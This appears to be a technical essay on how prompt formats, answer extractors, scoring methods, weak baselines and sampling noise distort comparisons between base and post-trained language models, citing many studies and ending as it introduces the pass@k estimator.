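When researchers compare a base model with its tuned version, the obvious precaution is to give both the same prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning projects, calls it non-negotiable to run both models through the identical script and to state the method with every score. A researcher who changes the prompt and the model together can't tell which one changed the score.

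Giving the base and tuned versions of a model the same prompt can make the comparison unfair. Post-training uses the chat template throughout, while the base model's training data may never have included the template's markers. When *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) put chat-formatted prompts into the base version of Qwen3 1.7B, the model produced gibberish. Comparing the two versions with the chat template would show a large gain from post-training, but much of it would come from the base model's unfamiliarity with the markers.

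An unfamiliar prompt can lower a tuned model's score too. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, trained with reinforcement learning, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model scored 89.7% with the prompt from its training and 54.3% with a different one. Neither prompt contained examples. Adding a cue of a few characters at the start of the answer raised the lower score to 92.4%, so that score had understated what the model could do.

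*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in a labelling task. Switching a tuned model from its chat format to a plain prompt that base models could also use changed the labels about as much as replacing the model with a neighbouring one did.

### Qwen2.5-Math with and without a template

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, asked six base models 500 mathematics questions in three formats: the bare question, the R1 template and the Qwen template. The R1 template, which DeepSeek had used to train its R1-Zero reasoning model, describes a conversation between a user and an assistant and includes an instruction to put the assistant's reasoning and answer inside separate tags. The Qwen template uses Qwen's chat markers and includes an instruction to reason step by step.

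GPT-4o-mini classified each response as either an attempt to answer the question or a continuation of the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than with the bare question. The Qwen2.5 models answered every bare question, but answered less often with the template.

The team then scored two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics tests, taking the most probable token at every step. They also tried the traditional prompt with four worked examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

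| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average of five tests | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| No template | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

The weights are the same in every row. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 rose from 0% to 69% when the researchers removed the text around the question. The ranking of the formats also depends on the test. Worked examples score higher than the Qwen template on MATH-500 but lower on average.

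Qwen's developers used question-and-answer data from a chat model in pre-training, and Liu and colleagues suggest they may have joined each question and answer into one running text. A bare question would then be the prompt format closest to what these models saw in training, which could explain the scores. The team couldn't test this because they had no access to the training text. If this is right, these models had already received something close to instruction tuning, which adds to the difficulty with recent base models that the refusal experiments raised.

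The starting format can greatly affect how much improvement is credited to reinforcement learning. Suppose someone trains the 7-billion-parameter model with the R1 template and reaches 65% on MATH-500. That is a gain of 65 points over the template's starting score, but the untrained model does better when given the bare question. Liu and colleagues warn that a mismatch between model and template can destroy reasoning performance at the start, and that training then rebuilds it.

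A method that doesn't change the model's weights can also improve results by correcting a bad starting format. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published method that skips or repeats layers of a network to suit each question. With the original set-up, the method's gain came from repairing the format of the answers. When the prompt already fixed the format, the method's first choice was always to run the network normally.

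Prompt format doesn't always explain a low score. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports unexpectedly poor results from a DeepSeek reasoning model on 100 school mathematics problems. The researchers suspected the prompt, but accuracy stayed between 38% and 44% under three formats, including the one DeepSeek recommends. They attributed the shortfall to their sampling method.

### What worked examples bring with them

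When a base model doesn't answer a question, the usual remedy is to add worked examples to the prompt. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports a small test of this on the base version of Gemma 2 9B, using three examples with written reasoning and 50 questions from each source. Accuracy rose by 20 to 54 percentage points, depending on the source, which closed much of the gap to the tuned model. But the base model set out its reasoning in the numbered steps the researchers needed at most 22% of the time. With so few questions the figures are rough, but they show that examples can bring out correct answers without reliably producing the required layout.

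The examples in a prompt show a model the task, but also how long an answer should be and how it should look. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) therefore prompted its base models with three examples in two versions, one with the original lists and emphasis and one with that formatting removed. Without such a control, a researcher may mistake a pattern copied from the prompt for a property of the model.

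Even with good examples in the prompt, a base model can perform well below its best. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* used a standard prompt with four worked mathematics problems, then added a short cue before the answer. One cue was just a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Cues raised the accuracy of four Olmo and Qwen3 base models by 16 to 43 points over the examples alone. The instruction-tuned Olmo gained only 1.6 points, and the version trained for long reasoning gained nothing. Anyone comparing the models with only the four worked examples would therefore have attributed to post-training many points that a short cue could also produce.

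Some of the effect may come from longer reasoning. When the researchers gave cues to tuned Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off, accuracy rose by 6 or 7 points and responses became roughly twice as long. A few short worked solutions may show a base model what to do but also lead it to end its reasoning early, which would help explain why Qwen2.5-Math did worse with examples than without.

Adding examples to the prompt doesn't always bring a base model up to the level of a trained one. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) gave base models four examples with correct answers, taken from the test set itself and excluding only the question being asked. The trained models had seen no examples of these eleven tasks, yet the best training method still outscored prompting for every model and on every measure. This is strong evidence that training helps, though the examples always used the same template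 as the question, so a better format might have raised the base models' scores.

### Does a base model aim at the right answer?

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to testing base models on reasoning at all. Pre-training teaches a model to predict likely text, which isn't always correct. A textbook may print a question, then a wrong answer, then an explanation of the mistake. A base model given "Question" and "Answer:" might therefore write "C. The answer is incorrect because..." This is a good continuation, but it would score zero on an exam.

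Better training data doesn't remove the problem, since good textbooks include mistakes on purpose. Chan and colleagues found such passages in Olmo's pre-training text, including one on a common error in applying supply and demand. In post-training, by contrast, the text after the assistant marker is always meant to fulfil the request, so the marker signals that a successful answer has to follow. Chan and colleagues therefore consider it fair to score a tuned model on correctness.

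Correct answers call for as much suspicion as wrong ones, because a model might reach them without following the logic. Earlier research found a mechanism in a language model that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary" by suppressing the name that has already appeared twice. The same rule would complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with C, because A and B have each appeared twice. That conclusion is valid, but the rule would also supply C after "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", where the conclusion doesn't follow.

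The objection's textbook case mostly goes away when a prompt contains several solved problems, because a wrong answer followed by a correction no longer fits the pattern. The "ANSWER KEY" heading that OpenAI used for GPT-4's exams makes a wrong answer even less likely. Base models do respond to this kind of evidence. The scores Zhao and colleagues measured fell sharply when the answers in the prompt didn't match their questions.

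The objection still partly holds. Four correct solutions to easy problems could come from an expert or from a decent student who will get the next, harder problem wrong, and the examples don't show which. The cue experiments support this, because four correct solutions had already made the task clear and performance could still improve a lot. A failure after worked examples is therefore better evidence of inability than a failure on a bare question, but it isn't proof.

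The objection is much weaker for successes. Chan and colleagues compare a base model to an image classifier trained to recognise tumours and then tested on predicting a patient's gender. They are right that we would learn little from its errors about classifiers trained to predict gender. But if it predicted gender accurately on new images, it would have that ability, whatever its developers had trained it for. The same applies to a base model that solves varied mathematics problems it hasn't memorised. The model may still be using a shallow rule, like the one about repeated names, but testers should check for this by changing the problems, as they must for tuned models.

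Chan and colleagues also warn against assuming that a reasoning bias in a base model will appear in tuned models. This warning applies even when the prompt includes good examples, because the examples change what the base model does only for that test.

### When the base model comes out ahead

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of models with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. The tests included GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems, and MedCalc, which asks for clinical calculations such as dosages. A model got credit for a question if any of its 20 answers was correct.

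On GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3 70B scored 95.4% and the tuned version 91.5%. Without examples, the base version scored 90.8% and the tuned version about 58%. The gap was similar for Kimi-K2, the largest model, at 31 points without examples and two points with them.

Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models depend on particular prompting patterns more than people assume. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that tuning damaged Llama's arithmetic, because eight examples in the prompt were enough to recover the missing 33 points. Inferring damage would repeat the error made with the quiz-sheet zero, except that here the tuned model is the one tested in an unfavourable format.

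On MedCalc without examples, the base version outscored the tuned version in six of eight pairs. Kimi-K2 fell from 76.2% to 70.1% after tuning, while Qwen3 8B rose from 52.1% to 56.8%. The largest reported gap, 33 points for Llama 3 3B, is doubtful because its base version has the same score as the base version of SmolLM 3B in six of the seven categories, which looks like a copying error.

The comparison also used different sampling methods for base and tuned models. For base models, the team started answers from different likely first tokens and then always took the most probable continuation. For tuned models, they used ordinary random sampling. This probably favoured the base models, since a different opening alone can add many points to a base model's score. Munjal and colleagues leave a test with equal sampling to future work. The study therefore can't rank base and tuned models in general,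 but it does show how unstable the ranking is.

The effect of worked examples also varied. Eight examples on GSM8K helped four of the eight base models and hurt the other four. For Qwen3 8B, examples lowered the GSM8K score from 97.7% to 93.0% but raised the MedCalc score from 52.1% to 72.4%, so using the same prompt style for both benchmarks would have understated what the model can do on one of them.

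### How much of the gain is left when the format is the same?

In *Reachability Is Not Realization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly measured how prompt format affects a gain from training. They collected questions that a base model missed in ordinary use but answered correctly at least once in repeated sampling. They then counted how many of these an RLVR-trained model answered correctly in ordinary use, once in its native format and once with a prompt shared with the base model.

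On GSM8K, the trained model correctly answered 46.4% of 125 such questions in its native format and 19.2% with the shared prompt. On DART, another mathematics set, it correctly answered 28.2% of 85 questions in its native format and 14.1% with the shared prompt. The improvement with the shared prompt was thus 41% as large on GSM8K and 50% as large on DART. The native format accounted for a large part of these newly correct answers, but training also had an effect without it.

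These percentages leave out questions that the base model answered correctly and the trained model got wrong, so they aren't shares of the whole score gain. The shared prompt may also have lowered the trained model's score, as the other prompt did with Olmo.

There is a more general reason why "the share due to format" has no single value. Write S(B, plain) for the base model's score with a plain prompt and S(T, chat) for the tuned model's score with its template. Then

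S(T, chat) − S(B, plain) = [S(T, plain) − S(B, plain)] + [S(T, chat) − S(T, plain)]

The difference between the tuned model with its template and the base model with a plain prompt combines two effects, that of the new weights under a plain prompt and that of the template on the tuned model. Suppose the base model scores 50% with the plain prompt and 10% with the template, while the tuned model scores 60% and 75%. The new weights then add 10 points and the template adds 15, for a total of 25. If we change the format first instead, the template lowers the base model's score by 40 points and the new weights add 65. Both calculations are correct, so a study should report all four scores.

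Other matched comparisons by Li and colleagues vary widely. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5 32B from 55.0% to 69.7% when both versions were given the same DART prompts, so a shared format doesn't erase every gain. Qwen3.5 35B, by contrast, scored 72.0% as a base model and 68.7% after full post-training. The difference is five questions out of 150, too few to call the tuned model worse, but it didn't show the expected lead over the base model.

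### Three ways to choose the prompts

Researchers have three main policies for choosing prompts, and each suits a different question.

| Policy | Question it answers | Whom it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt for both | What do the new weights change under this prompt? | Whichever model knows the format better |
| Native format for each | What does a user gain by switching to the tuned model? | Usually the tuned model |
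| Best format found for each | Which model can do more within a set search budget? | The model whose prompts got more effort |

A result from a single shared prompt might not hold under another. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) addressed this well by using three prompt setups to compare how accurately base and tuned models predict people's decisions. Base models won when each model had its native format. They also won five comparisons for every one they lost when both models received the same plain prompt, and 5.3 for every one they lost when both received the tuned model's chat template. Since base models won even in the tuned model's format, their lead comes from their weights.

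A shared prompt can also change the size of a result without changing its direction. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) found that tuned Qwen2.5 models agreed with a reference ranking more than their base versions did, both with plain prompts and with the chat template. But the template made the margin much larger for two of the tuned models. It would be safe to report which model agreed more, but risky to report the margin without naming the format.

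Native formats are the natural choice for someone deciding which model to use, but a base model has no format of its own, so the researcher has to invent one. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gave tuned models a direct question in their chat template and base models a statement to complete. The prompts were deliberately simple and weren't adapted to each model. That is reasonable for comparing ordinary use, but not for claiming that the base model can't do something.

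A test of capability should use the best prompt format found for each model, because a capability is what a model can do given a stated amount of effort to elicit it. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*. They gave each tuned model the template from its training, and gave the Qwen2.5 32B base model no template because that clearly worked better than the alternatives. The base model averaged 16.8% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest, while a version trained on 920 solutions from DeepSeek R1 averaged 61.2%. The gap is more convincing because the base model had a prompt format that suited it.

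The policy is fair only if both sides get the same amount of prompt searching, since tuned models are sensitive to wording too. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for the tuned Llama 2 70B. In Sadrieh's own tests, 54% of the variability on individual questions came from how specific wordings interacted with specific questions, so the best prompt on average will still be poor for some questions. A researcher who tries many prompts on the test questions and keeps the highest score will partly be selecting for luck, so the search needs a separate set of questions.

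A program can do some of the searching for a suitable prompt. In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan proposes briefly training a soft prompt, a short series of numerical vectors placed before the input, while the model's own weights stay fixed. This is meant to teach a base model the expected format so that the test measures what the model knows. With enough training, a soft prompt can learn more than format, so the amount of training has to count towards the elicitation budget and should be the same for the base model and the tuned model.

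## How much of a reported gain comes from the way answers are scored?

A model's score also depends on how testers mark its output. A right answer counts as wrong if the model writes it where the answer extractor doesn't search.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. The question asks for the average speed of a girl who ran 100 metres, and the correct option is B, 5 metres per second. The base model Qwen2.5 7B ends its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained with RLVR on mathematics ends its reply with B inside a typesetting command that draws a box around the final answer. A scoring program that reads only boxed answers marks the base model wrong and the trained model right.

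Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the box-only extractor reports that training raised accuracy by 30.6 percentage points. Lyu scored the same outputs again with one extractor that accepts a stated answer either in a box or in ordinary text, and the gain fell to 9.8 points. The other 20.8 points are a *format gain*, the part of a score increase that comes from writing answers where the extractor looks. In general,

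reported gain = acc(RL, h) − acc(base, h)

fixed-extractor gain = acc(RL, ω) − acc(base, ω)

format share = (reported gain − fixed-extractor gain) / reported gain

Here acc is accuracy, h is an extractor from public evaluation code, and ω is Lyu's fixed extractor, which applies the same rules to both models. On the ARC-Challenge outputs, the format share is 20.8 / 30.6, or 68%.

The fixed extractor looks for an option letter in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", after "Answer:", alone on a line, or after the word "option" or "choice". If it finds none, Lyu counts the question as wrong instead of skipping it, because skipping hard questions makes a model look more accurate.

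The table shows the gain that five extractors report on these same ARC-Challenge outputs.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Reported gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark code | Last box only | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box; failing that, the whole reply | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | Box or stated answer | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Box, stated answer, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
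| simple-evals | A line of the form "Answer: B" | −1.8 |

Even 9.8 points probably overstates the gain. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 replies, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct letter, usually because the base model had written the whole option on a line of its own. Lyu also had language models read both models' replies to 80 of the questions, and they judged 90% of each model's answers correct. A sample of 80 is too small to rule out a difference of a few points, but on this measure most of the original 30.6-point gain disappears.

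The loss in the last row has a similar cause. OpenAI's simple-evals searches for a line specified in its own prompt, but Lyu's prompts did not include that instruction, and the trained model put its answers in boxes.

### What remained of the gain in four pairs of models

Lyu repeated this comparison for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models from the SimpleRL project. Each pair is a public base model and a version of it trained with RLVR, without first being fine-tuned on demonstrations. The tests were ARC-Challenge, MMLU (which covers general knowledge) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). All three fall outside the mathematics used for training, so people may take a gain on them as evidence that the training improved reasoning more broadly.

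Lyu used extractors copied from public code and two prompts, one of which asked for the answer in a box. The analysis kept only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, because a share of a gain near zero means little. The fixed extractor also had to find an answer in at least half of each model's replies, at rates no more than 20 points apart. In the 46 comparisons that met both conditions, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The format share, which is the total format gain divided by the total reported gain, was 82%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%.

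The main reason is that training made the models more likely to put their answers in boxes. In the replies to these three tests whose answers the fixed extractor could read, the base models used a box 26.6% of the time and the trained models 58.3%. On the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH-500, both kinds of model used a box at least 96% of the time, and the box-only extractors showed almost no format gain.

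Asking for a boxed answer in the prompt lowered the format share only from 86% to 79%, because the trained models followed the request more often than the base models did.

Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so the result needed a check by other means. Two language models read 2,720 of the replies and recorded the final answer in each, and a third resolved their few disagreements. None had access to the answer key or the name of the model that wrote each reply. Their readings put the format share at 77%. They agreed with the fixed extractor on 98.6% of the replies in which it had found a letter. Where it had found nothing, they often found an answer, and those answers were correct more often for the trained models than for the base models, so the fixed extractor had slightly understated the real improvement. The sample is too small to distinguish 77% from 82%, and no person has checked the replies.

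### Where the 82% does not apply

The 82% doesn't measure how inflated published results are, because Lyu chose the prompts, generated new outputs, and applied box-first extractors to tests for which their developers don't use them. The format share also depended heavily on the extractor. It was about 85% for the extractors that read only boxes and 56% for the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also reads letters in the text.

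The SimpleRL team based its own evaluation on the Qwen2.5-Math code. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B on MMLU, its published scores differ from both of Lyu's readings:

| Scores on MMLU | Base model | After RLVR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by the SimpleRL team | 38.0% | 56.6% | 18.6 |
| Lyu's outputs, box-only extractor | 24.0% | 55.8% | 31.8 |
| Lyu's outputs, fixed extractor | 53.6% | 57.4% | 3.8 |

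The trained model's three scores are within two points of each other, while the base model's range from 24.0% to 53.6%. We would expect this pattern if the published evaluation had missed many of the base model's answers. But the SimpleRL team used a different prompt and sampled at a higher temperature, and scoring Lyu's outputs with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor gives a loss of 12.2 points. The extractor alone therefore can't explain the published gain, and Lyu doesn't claim that it does.

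The four pairs also come from one group of releases, and the three with Qwen base models account for nearly all of the reported gain. The result did not hold for the one larger pair with enough gains to analyse, Qwen2.5 32B before and after training with another method, DAPO. The format share for that pair was 2.1% over nine comparisons, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu had decided before generating these outputs that a share below 40% would limit the main result to models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

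The larger pair also came from a different laboratory and used a different training recipe, so model size may not be the cause. How often the models boxed their answers explains more. When the prompt asked for a box, the 32-billion-parameter base model used one 99% of the time, compared with 42% for the base models of the four smaller pairs, so training could raise its rate very little. When the prompt didn't ask for a box, neither the base model nor the trained model used one often.

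A fixed extractor can also fail. In a small pilot with Llama 3.1 8B, training moved answers out of the places the extractor searches, and the measured score fell by 19 points. Among the answers the extractor could read, the trained model was about as accurate as the base model (75.5% against 73.8%). The main result excludes this pair because it requires the extractor to read both models' answers at similar rates. A fall in score after training therefore needs the same check as a rise.

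Because of these limits, we don't know how common the problem is, but many published results could have it. Lyu looked at 18 recent releases of reasoning models and found 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside the training domain. At least 13 of those sets were scored by a program that read the generated text.

### Strict and lenient scorers

In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) checked whether extra points reflected better answers in models they had trained themselves. Their starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures what a later stage of post-training adds.

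The models solved the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. A strict scorer read only the number after four hash signs, the layout that training rewarded. A lenient scorer used that number if there was one and otherwise took the last number in the reply. The gains split as follows:

strict gain = (γ₀ − γ_RL) + lenient gain

For each model, γ is the lenient score minus the strict score, so it measures how many points the model loses because its answer is in the wrong place. The term in brackets is how many fewer points the model loses this way after training than before.

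| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | 31.3 | 5.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 65.6% | 85.4% | 19.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | 13.9 | −0.2 |

Rewording the request, without any training, raised the smallest Qwen model's strict score on school mathematics from 11.1% to 54.4%, which is two thirds of the gain from 100 training steps. A single worked example had about the same effect. Without these comparisons, a reader might take the higher strict score after training to mean that the model had learned school mathematics.

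When Chang and colleagues rewarded correct answers without requiring the hash signs, the same model's gain under strict scoring fell from 62.7 to 7.3 points, averaged over three training runs. Most of the 62.7-point gain therefore depended on rewarding the layout.

The lenient scorer can also be wrong, since the last number in a reply may not be the answer. So two people read 625 replies from three of the experiments and judged which final answer each one gave. By their judgements, Qwen2.5 1.5B gained between 2.1 and 4.8 points in correct answers, depending on how the unclear replies are counted. That is consistent with the lenient scorer's 4.6, but the 95% interval runs from −27 to +30, so the readings can't establish that the answers improved. They do show that the strict scorer overstated the gain, by about 34 of the 64 points even at the lower end of the interval for the overstatement.

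### Scoring by likelihood

Testers can avoid extraction on multiple-choice questions by never asking the model to write anything. They take the probability the model assigns to each option and count the most probable one as its answer. For an option o made up of tokens o₁ to oₙ, after a question x, the score is

score(o) = Σₜ log p(oₜ | x, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

If the options are single letters, scoring only involves comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. If they are full phrases, longer ones tend to score lower because each extra token multiplies in another probability below one, so testers often divide the score by length.

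Suppose a base model, after "Answer:", gives B a probability of 5%, A 2%, C and D 1% each, and other text the remaining 91%. Likelihood scoring records B as the model's answer. If the model generated text instead, it would start with one of the letters only 9% of the time, and an extractor would usually find no answer. Both measurements are correct, but the likelihood score shows which option the model ranks highest, while the score from generated text shows what a user would receive.

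Likelihood scoring has no format gain of the kind Lyu measured, because there is no written reply to search for an answer. The default MMLU task in lm-evaluation-harness, a public testing program, is scored this way. The method suits base models but is less suitable for testing reasoning, because the model has to choose an answer before writing any working. A tuned model that improves mainly by working through problems step by step could therefore show little gain.

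Scores based on likelihoods shouldn't be compared with scores based on generated text. The difference is easy to miss because one release can use both methods. For Tulu 3, a family of openly documented tuned models, the main MMLU result came from likelihoods and the MMLU-Pro result came from generated text.

### Baselines that are too low

Other evaluation flaws besides a poor extractor can understate a base model's ability. In a 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model well below the one in its official release or in a standardised evaluation. In several, even the trained model scored below those figures. The essay lists likely causes, including unsuitable prompt formats, weak parsing of answers, poor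 sampling temperatures and low limits on output length.

One of the papers reported that training Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which started at about 49% on MATH-500, raised its score by 28.8 points with correct rewards and by 21.4 points with random rewards. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured the same starting model at 64.3% in a standardised evaluation. If the trained models' scores stayed the same, the gains would shrink to between 13 and 14 points with correct rewards and about 6 points with random rewards.

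A better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score, and then more of the original gain would remain. Chandak and colleagues couldn't test this because they compared published numbers and did not rerun the models. Their essay shows that the papers gave too little evidence for the size of their gains, but it doesn't show that the gains were false.

They also compared some trained models, tested without examples, with official scores for base models that had examples in the prompt. They accept that this isn't fully fair, but argue that training that is claimed to improve reasoning should at least help more than a few examples in the prompt. This argument is reasonable for a claim about what a model can do, but less so for a claim about how it responds to a question asked without examples.

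Weak baselines also occur outside language model research. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, cite a review of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the researchers understated how well the standard methods perform.

### How much can a score change by chance?

Even with a good extractor and a sensible prompt, the same model can get quite different scores because sampling relies on random numbers. The *seed* is the number that starts the random sequence, and changing it can change which problems the model solves.

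If a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ, and there are n problems, the standard deviation of its score between seeds is

SD = (1/n) √(Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

The 2024 AIME set has 30 problems. Suppose a model always solves or always misses 20 of them and has an even chance on each of the other ten. Its score then has a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points across seeds. If testers run it twice, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 7.5 points, though the model hasn't changed. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation of the score to 1.7 points, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from having only 30 problems, because the model might do better or worse on another 30.

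Hochlehnert and colleagues measured this variation in nine reasoning models. Across 20 random seeds, scores on the 2024 AIME problems varied by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature moved average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens from sampling, moved them by up to 8. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed one AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. The researchers recommend using at least ten seeds for tests this small and choosing the best sampling settings for each model.

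They then retested published models under these rules. Several had been made by applying reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests for models made this way. In the retest, the three Open-RS models averaged between 28.9% and 31.3% on the 2024 AIME problems, against 28.7% for the starting model, which is well within the noise. Of the models trained this way, only DeepScaleR improved significantly across the range of tests.

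The gains from training base models held up much better:

| Starting model | Base score, MATH-500 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 51.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 64.3% | 76.5% to 79.4%, three methods |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.6% | 77.9% and 83.9%, two methods |

Variation between random seeds can't plausibly explain gains this large on 500 problems. Nor can an extractor that reads only boxed answers, because the evaluation used a more tolerant one that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions. The gains are therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning improves how often these models answer correctly in ordinary use.

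The prompt may still account for part of the gains. Liu and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored 69.0% on MATH-500 when given only the question. Measured from that score, the best result for this model in the table would be a gain of about 10 points instead of 15. In the retest, the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B scored only 3.3%, while the instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%. In Lyu's tests, the same base model ran to the output limit on nearly every question, so the 3.3% may be due more to its failure to stop than to poor mathematical ability.

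### Preference ratings and imitation models

Many requests to chat assistants have no answer key, so testers rely on preference ratings by people or language models. These ratings don't require software to extract a final answer from each reply, but they can reflect how a reply looks as well as whether it is right.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed how much a reported gain can depend on the way answers are scored. Developers at the time were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's replies, and some claimed that their models nearly matched it. The team trained its own imitation models from GPT-2 and LLaMA base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The largest training set had 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had shared online.

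In a blind comparison on 255 requests, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of the best imitation model's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Adding more imitation data barely changed the ratings, but starting from a larger base model improved both the ratings and the test scores.

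For example, ChatGPT and the imitation model were both asked to explain how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Both wrote an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the imitation model's was wrong throughout, but a crowd worker without training in the subject would have had trouble recognizing the errors.

The knowledge and factual tests gave every model worked examples, which strengthens the design because the base models had help with the format. The results are weaker evidence that imitation damages ability, because conversational training may have made the models worse at the short-answer layout of these tests. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between the conversational and short-answer styles.

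When the team trained an imitation model on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers resembling one of the factual tests, its accuracy on that test improved greatly and approached ChatGPT's. The gains depended on what the training data covered, so the experiment doesn't support a general rule that fine-tuning changes only style.

Using a language model as judge didn't remove the problem, because GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'. GPT-4 also gave most of URIAL's scores, so those scores are weak evidence that a prompted base model matches an assistant's ability.

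Testers can correct for some of these preferences statistically. To correct for length, they fit a model such as

log-odds(judge prefers A) = quality difference + β × length difference

and then calculate what the judge would choose if the lengths were equal. AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chat models, introduced a length-controlled score in 2024. The same approach can include headings, lists and bold text.

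The correction can remove credit for real quality when a reply is longer because it includes something the user needs. It also can't detect errors. The two explanations of reinforcement learning had much the same layout, so controlling for layout would do little to separate the correct one from the wrong one. Detecting errors takes a judge who knows the subject, or questions with answers that someone can check.

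### What is a well-placed answer worth?

A developer might reply that format is part of the task. If a program has to extract the model's answer and pass it to other software, an answer it can't find is useless, however good the reasoning. People also benefit from a clearly stated conclusion. On this view, a model that learns to put its answers in boxes has improved, and it should score higher with the box-only extractor.

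The reply supports the claim that the tuned model is more useful as shipped, and it can also support the claim that the model is more reliable. In another pilot by Lyu, with a prompt that asked for a boxed letter in a different way, Qwen2.5-Math 7B gave no readable answer in 45% of its replies to MMLU questions, and its trained version gave none in 24%. Training had made the model answer more consistently, which a user would notice. But the readable answers were about equally accurate, at 55.8% for the base model and 56.7% for the trained one, so the result does not support the claim that the trained model can do something the base model could not.

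Whether the format is useful depends on what the user wants. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to put its answers in boxes, then asked it to put them after four hash signs instead. Before training, the model followed that request 95% of the time. In four of five training runs, the rate fell by between 35 and 74 percentage points, and in the fifth it rose by 2.5. When the trained models didn't follow the request, they nearly always used a box. For someone whose software looks for the hash signs, those four runs made the model less useful, even though its mathematics may have been as good as before.

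The answer a model puts in the right place can also differ from the one it worked out. In the same study, a model trained to use the hash signs answered 500 harder mathematics problems. In 67 replies, it put the correct value in a box and a wrong one after the hash signs. In one of these, it derived −50 and then reported 50.

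## Does repeated sampling show that the base model already had the ability?

Most of the scores so far come from one answer per question, or from an average over single answers. A base model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts gets almost no credit this way, although it can clearly write a correct solution. Researchers therefore sample many answers to each problem and report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

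pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Testers don't know p, so they draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The standard estimate is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

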